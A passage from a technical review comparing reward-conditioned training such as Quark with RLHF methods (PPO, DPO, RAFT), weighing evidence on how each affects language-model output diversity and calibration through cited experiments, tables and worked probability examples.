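| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Both methods lost a little variety in two-word sequences and almost none in three-word sequences. Their toxicity levels were similar, so this is close to a comparison at equal proxy reward. On creative-writing prompts, which neither method was trained on, Quark scored 0.01 higher on both measures. When the task was to change a text's sentiment, the two methods were again within 0.01 of each other.

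Quark's advantage was in fluency. Human judges found its text more fluent than PPO's in 28% of pairs, less fluent in 18%, and equally fluent in the rest.

Removing Quark's KL penalty left its diversity scores unchanged, at 0.79 and 0.83 on the validation prompts. The reward tokens and the training data, rather than the penalty, must therefore account for most of the diversity that Quark kept.

Of the diversity experiments described here, this one comes closest to isolating reward conditioning, because both methods used the same starting model and scorer. Its weakness is that it measures diversity by distinct word sequences, so 25 continuations could all make the same point in different words and still score well. On the sentiment task, PPLM, an older steering method, scored 0.86 and 0.85 on the same measure, even though its text had a perplexity of 142. A stronger test would compare the meanings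 of several answers to each prompt, at equal gold reward.

### Dropping the low-scoring text

Quark normally trains on all five reward bins, each with its own token. Lu and colleagues also tried training on the top bin alone, which turns the method into repeated filtered fine-tuning.

| Training data | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences | Distinct three-word sequences |
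|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five bins | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Top bin only | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Training on only the top bin made the model's outputs less toxic, but also less fluent and much less varied. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the top-scoring texts. Quark ordinarily takes a fifth of its training examples from the top bin, so training on only that bin uses each top text five times as often for the same number of updates. In line with this explanation, collecting new samples more often increased diversity when the number of updates stayed the same.

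A perfect learner would write the same text in both cases, so the difference comes from learning with limited data. A "good" token may therefore do little to protect a developer who has only a few hundred good examples.

Toxicity differed between the two versions, so stronger selection may account for some of the lost variety, but the loss looks far too large for that to be the whole explanation. PPO had cut toxicity from 52% to 4.4% while lowering the score for distinct two-word sequences by only 0.05. The further reduction of two percentage points came with a drop of 0.36.

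### The dispute over text-davinci-002

A similar confusion between conditioning and filtering arose over text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model in which people first noticed mode collapse. When users asked it for a random number, it strongly favoured 97. Several people on the AI safety forums blamed RLHF before learning that OpenAI had trained the model on highly rated samples instead.

The commenter who disputed Steiner's case for conditioning considered text-davinci-002 the closest existing example of what Steiner recommended. The commenter argued that if conditioning preserved variety, this model's outputs should be noticeably more varied than those of text-davinci-003, its successor trained with RLHF.

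Steiner suggested that fine-tuning on ratings of a model's own outputs might amount to a step of reinforcement learning, which would explain why the model favored 97. The commenter saw no reason to believe this except a wish to save the original theory, and thought the cause was more likely to be too much fine-tuning or a technical detail such as weight decay. OpenAI had published very few details of the training, but Steiner found a remark that the model was already overfitting after one pass through the data, and that training continued because another test score kept improving.

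Both explanations have some merit. Training on the best samples selects for reward, but that selection alone doesn't make a model favour one number if raters like all numbers equally. Overfitting can easily cause this. If the only highly rated reply to a request for a random number happens to be 97, a model trained on it many times will learn to output 97.

In a separate forum debate about RLHF, one participant said that supervised fine-tuning caused almost all the changes people had blamed on RLHF. He agreed that the models had lost entropy across many domains, but said this was intentional. He also noted that users can't restore the lost variety just by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely.

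Text-davinci-002 shows that mode collapse can occur without reinforcement learning, which weakens any argument that supervised training must preserve variety. But it is poor evidence against reward conditioning, because the model was trained without reward labels and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, without low-rated text alongside the highly rated text. Quark's experiment with the top bin suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

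### What RLHF does beyond supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning may cause some mode collapse, but RLHF adds to it. Kirk and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at successive stages of training. For summarizing Reddit posts, they trained a supervised model on about 120,000 posts with human summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 comparisons, and then ran PPO with a KL penalty of 0.05. For following instructions, they used existing models built in much the same way.

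Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced per-prompt diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning. It also reduced across-prompt diversity on some measures, though by less, which suggests that the model's answers to different questions had become more alike. Their evidence is stronger than a simple count of distinct word sequences because they corrected that count for length and also measured diversity in meaning and logical relations.

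The RLHF models also performed better, as judged by GPT-4, both on familiar kinds of prompt and on new ones such as news articles. Some of the lost variety may therefore have been bad answers. Kirk and colleagues also included best-of-16 sampling to help separate the reward model's effect from the optimizer's, but they concentrated on the supervised and RLHF models because best-of-n takes too much computation for most practical uses.

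The supervised models in this study imitated demonstrations and never saw reward labels, so a model conditioned on a high reward might lose more variety than they did. In the instruction task, the demonstrations came from text-davinci-003, which was itself an RLHF model. The supervised model trained on them still produced more varied outputs than the model produced by fine-tuning it with PPO.

The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* extends the finding from wording to ideas by comparing base and aligned models. It examines whether language models could stand in for groups of people in psychology experiments. The researchers simulated groups by varying the prompt or the temperature, then tested ten open models on associations between words and colours and on judgements of how similar two concepts are. Alignment reduced the diversity of the simulated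 groups. Because this kind of comparison measures the combined effect of all alignment training, it can't show whether reinforcement learning in particular caused the loss.

### Repeated filtering compared with reinforcement learning

Ahmadian and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a filtering method called RAFT. For each prompt, RAFT draws k answers, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the model to predict it, then repeats this with the updated model. RLOO, their preferred reinforcement learning method, also draws k answers, but it raises the probability of those that score above the average of the others and lowers that of the rest.

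With a KL penalty of 0.1, RAFT and RLOO ended up equally far from the starting model, and RLOO achieved higher reward. At penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, RAFT drifted further than RLOO and still achieved lower reward. The penalty can affect RAFT only by changing which answer is selected for training. If all the candidates have drifted, RAFT still trains on one of them at full weight, whereas RLOO can lower the probability of those that drifted most. Supervised training on selected outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to its base distribution.

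The two methods produced equally varied wording when k was 4, with scores of 0.10 for single words and 0.43 for two-word sequences. When k was 2, RAFT scored slightly higher (0.12 and 0.47, compared with 0.11 and 0.44), but its replies were also shorter. Ahmadian and colleagues generally evaluated the models by taking the most likely token at each step, which gives only one answer per prompt. These scores therefore don't measure whether answers to the same prompt became less varied.

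RAFT has no reward tokens and discards every losing answer, so it shares the weaknesses of training Quark on only the top bin. The results show a risk of filtering, but they give little evidence about how a model trained on labelled winners and losers would behave.

### Reinforcement learning that keeps more variety

Researchers have since found ways to protect variety within reinforcement learning. For example, models trained with GX-Chen and colleagues' method of adjusting rewards gave more distinct kinds of answer to creative questions than models trained with standard algorithms. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also train explicitly for diversity. Reward conditioning can target diversity too. When Lu and colleagues used the share of non-repeated word sequences as Quark's reward, a small GPT-2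 model's score rose from 0.04 to 0.35. However, that reward measured repetition within a text rather than variety between texts.

Another approach is to build in variety before reinforcement learning begins. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trains models to solve problems in several distinct modes, with either a prefix or a separate model for each mode. The experiments measure variety by pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a 50% chance of success, two independent attempts solve it 75% of the time, but if the second attempt copies the first, the chance stays at 50%.

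After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the mode-conditioned models solved the same share of problems as the ordinary models when given one attempt, and a larger share when given two or more. This advantage remained when both kinds of model were trained with an algorithm that rewards pass@k directly, so mode conditioning can be combined with that kind of training.

These experiments used separate models because reinforcement learning might break the link between a prefix and its mode unless the reward also depends on the model following the prefix. The same problem could arise if a model is trained with "good" and "bad" tokens and then with PPO. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with mode tokens. Success with mode tokens isn't evidence for reward conditioning, though, because a mode token specifies the kind of answer and a reward token specifies its quality.

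For tasks with checkable answers, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the loss of diversity under reinforcement learning as a problem of overtraining. If that is right, stopping earlier or using more varied data may help, as with filtered fine-tuning.

A developer can also change the objective. The KL penalty combines a charge for text that the base model finds unlikely with a bonus for entropy, and both normally have the weight β. If the entropy bonus has its own weight α, the optimum becomes

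π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(β/α)·exp(r(x)/α).

With the ordinary penalty, an answer that is 99 times as common as an equally rewarded one stays 99 times as common. When α is twice β, it becomes only about 10 times as common.

As with GX-Chen and colleagues' method, the change also makes bizarre text more likely. At equal reward, a text that was a billion times rarer than an ordinary answer becomes only about 32,000 times rarer. Conditioning on a threshold avoids this increase, but it also cannot make a rare good answer more likely relative to a common good one.

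## Evidence on calibration

If Steiner's argument about scoring rules is right, reward conditioning should keep a model better calibrated than RLHF does. Researchers have measured calibration in base models, supervised models and models tuned on rewards or preferences, but apparently no one has published a test of whether a reward-conditioned language model's confidence matches its accuracy. The claim for conditioning therefore rests on the argument about its training loss.

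### What the two objectives favour

Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. If it gives A probability q and trains on the right answers, its average next-token loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The expected loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.67 nats, and rises to 1.85 nats at q = 0.99. In general, the loss is a proper scoring rule because, if p is the true distribution, its expected value exceeds the minimum by KL(p‖q), which is zero only when q equals p.

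Suppose training gives one point for each right answer. The expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), where q is the probability that the model answers A. This increases linearly up to q = 1, so always answering A earns 0.60, while answering A 60% of the time earns only 0.52. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting probabilities, but the reward itself does not favour q = 0.6.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the scoring-rule argument from single tokens to meanings. They group replies such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" together, and define a model's confidence as the probability of its most common meaning. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone would lower its loss. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could lower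 its loss by about 0.02 nats per question by making its most common answer less likely in those cases.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy to learn. They expect this improvement to be easy when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings.

### What a conditioned model is calibrated to

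The "true probabilities" in this argument are frequencies in the training data. For a conditioned model, they are the frequencies in text with the requested label, which can differ from how often each answer is right.

Suppose the base model in the example gives A 60% and B 40%, which matches how often each is right. Raters approve of A 90% of the time and of B 30%. Approved A's make up 54% of all replies and approved B's 12%, so a perfect learner conditioned on approval gives A 0.54/0.66, or 82%. The table compares this with the optimum of KL-penalised RLHF (the exponential tilt) under three settings. The last column shows each model's extra loss, in nats, from misstating how often A is right.

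| Model | Probability of A | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 0 |
| Conditioned on approval | 82% | 0.13 |
| RLHF, reward = approval rate, β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 1.89 |
| RLHF, reward = log approval rate, β = 0.1 | 99.999% | 3.88 |
| RLHF, reward = log approval rate, β = 1 | 82% | 0.13 |

The conditioned model predicts approved replies perfectly, but it overstates A's chance of being right by 22 points. RLHF overstates that chance by 40 points at β = 0.1 and by the same 22 points in the last row. With the plain approval rate as the reward, β = 0.55 would also give A 82%. The gap between the methods therefore comes from the settings developers choose for RLHF, which usually make the penalty much weaker than this.

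A conditioned model still contains the information needed to correct its calibration. In the example, 34% of replies are not approved, and 18% of those are A. Weighting the share of A under each label by how common that label is gives 0.66 × 82% + 0.34 × 18%, which is the original 60%. A developer could do this with any model that has learned both labels and how often each applies, but not with a model trained only on approved replies, which has no second label to average over.

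Reward conditioning can still make a model miscalibrated when raters are perfectly accurate. Suppose A is the right answer 60% of the time, and the model writes its own training replies, answering A 60% of the time regardless of which answer is right in a given case. Raters who approve only right answers then approve A's that make up 36% of all replies and B's that make up 16%, so the conditioned model answers A 69% of the time. Each round of training on the newest model's outputs multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and after five rounds the model answers A 92% of the time. If the training text instead comes from people who know the answer, approved text contains A 60% of the time and the conditioned model stays calibrated. Offline training on informed human text is therefore safer for calibration than a loop like Quark's, which trains the model on its own outputs.

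### Base models and tuned models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots accuracy against the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer letter on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions across the exams that OpenAI tested. But the plots compare the model before and after all of its post-training, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

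Later work by Nakkiran and colleagues covers many more models, with over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. They drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident.

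A useful comparison for reward conditioning involves three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The supervised model was trained with the same loss as reward conditioning, but without reward labels.

In the same experiments, likelihood training stopped helping when base models reasoned step by step about school mathematics. The models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues had expected poor calibration here because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. A conditioned model that reasons at length would have the same problem.

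Their theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training data and that training stops before the loss on new data starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because accuracy is still improving, which can leave the classifiers severely overconfident. OpenAI may have done much the same with text-davinci-002.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, in three ways on the same data. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured its confidence from the probabilities of the permitted answers. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". To calculate calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.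 The last column of the table shows the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training did far better than GRPO and DPO. Both of those methods still lowered the calibration error, although the abstract claims that they "degraded confidence reliability". Only DPO made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, but accuracy can't fully explain it, because on trivia questions without supporting documents, accuracy changed by less than a point under either method and the error still fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and 0.172 with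 DPO.

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised training can repair calibration but doesn't measure how much the earlier training damaged it. The supervised training also had the advantage of correct answers as targets, including correct judgments of the model's own work, which a "good" label based on approval doesn't provide.

The difference in calibration mattered in a system Xie and colleagues built, which looks up documents whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because the model's confidence was nearly always close to zero or one. With the supervised model, the rate rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

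### Preference tuning with better settings

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace overconfidence to the KL penalty. The optimum of RLHF or DPO raises raters' preferences to the power 1/β, as in the earlier example of readers' approval. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at β = 0.1, if 80% of raters prefer one of two replies that are equally likely under the base model, the optimum gives the preferred reply 99.9999% of the probability.

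Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy part of the penalty its own weight α, as described at the end of the previous section. This raises the preferences to the power 1/α. At α = β = 1, the optimum is a reply's base probability times the share of raters who prefer it, which has the same form as conditioning on approval. It therefore has the same limitation of matching raters' preferences rather than the truth.

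Slocum and colleagues tested calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA. They started from a supervised version of Mistral 7B and read the probabilities of the four answer letters. Ordinary DPO made calibration significantly worse. Raising α above β, which also made the model's text more varied, brought calibration error below the starting model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

For one-letter answers, a larger α flattens the probabilities in much the same way as a higher sampling temperature, so raising the temperature may achieve some of this gain without retraining. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting the temperature reduced a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113, while fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced it to 0.024.

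*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* also reports results from training with each part of its loss alone. Training with only the supervised part gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration, so supervised fine-tuning does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. Training with only the calibration part gave almost no calibration error but 25% accuracy, no better than guessing. A model can be perfectly calibrated at that accuracy by giving each of four options 25%, so a comparison between conditioning and RLHF should report accuracy as well as calibration.

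### Confidence stated in words

The measurements above use token probabilities or repeated sampling, but chatbot users usually see only the text. A model can write "I'm 90% sure" regardless of the probability it assigns to its answer.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested stated confidence in two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The calibration error was 0.33 and 0.27 on a dataset about humour, and 0.62 and 0.45 on one about emotional tone. Fitting a standard correction curve to labelled examples reduced all four errors to 0.03 or less. But on the humour task, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome was about 0.23 after the correction, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%. The corrected confidence was therefore accurate on average but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Both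 tasks involved judgements about text rather than factual questions, and without a comparison with the models before tuning, the results don't show what caused the errors.

The scoring-rule argument gives little reason to expect conditioning to preserve calibration here. A conditioned model learns how often approved text expresses certainty. Suppose half of all replies say "I'm certain" and half say "I think", and raters approve of 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second. The conditioned model will say "I'm certain" 60% of the time, even if the two kinds of reply are equally accurate.

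### Requested and achieved scores

A reward-conditioned model can also be miscalibrated about its own label. If a user asks for a score of 8, the replies should score 8, and if a user asks for the top tenth, every reply should fall in the top tenth. Nobody appears to have measured this for language models either. Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0 but didn't report what the reward model gave the replies. Korbak and colleagues reported an average toxicity score, which shows that the "good" token has an effect, but not what share of the sentences would have been labeled "good".

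A failure would barely raise the training loss, as with the rare disasters discussed earlier. If the label marks the top tenth of replies, a model that ignores the label but otherwise predicts text perfectly has an average loss only 0.33 nats higher per reply, or about 0.001 nats per token for a 300-token reply.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests when requests for a particular score are likely to succeed, although they did not apply it to reward labels. If we group replies by score instead of meaning, a model should match the requested score when it can predict the reply's score before writing it. Such prediction seems plausible for politeness or length, which a model can settle from the first few words. It is much less plausible for a mathematical proof, whose score may depend on a step the model has not yet generated.

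Quark would be convenient for both measurements because Lu and colleagues train its log-probabilities directly and score each text as a whole. An experimenter could count how many replies generated with the top reward token score in the top reward bin, then compare answer probabilities with accuracy under each reward token.
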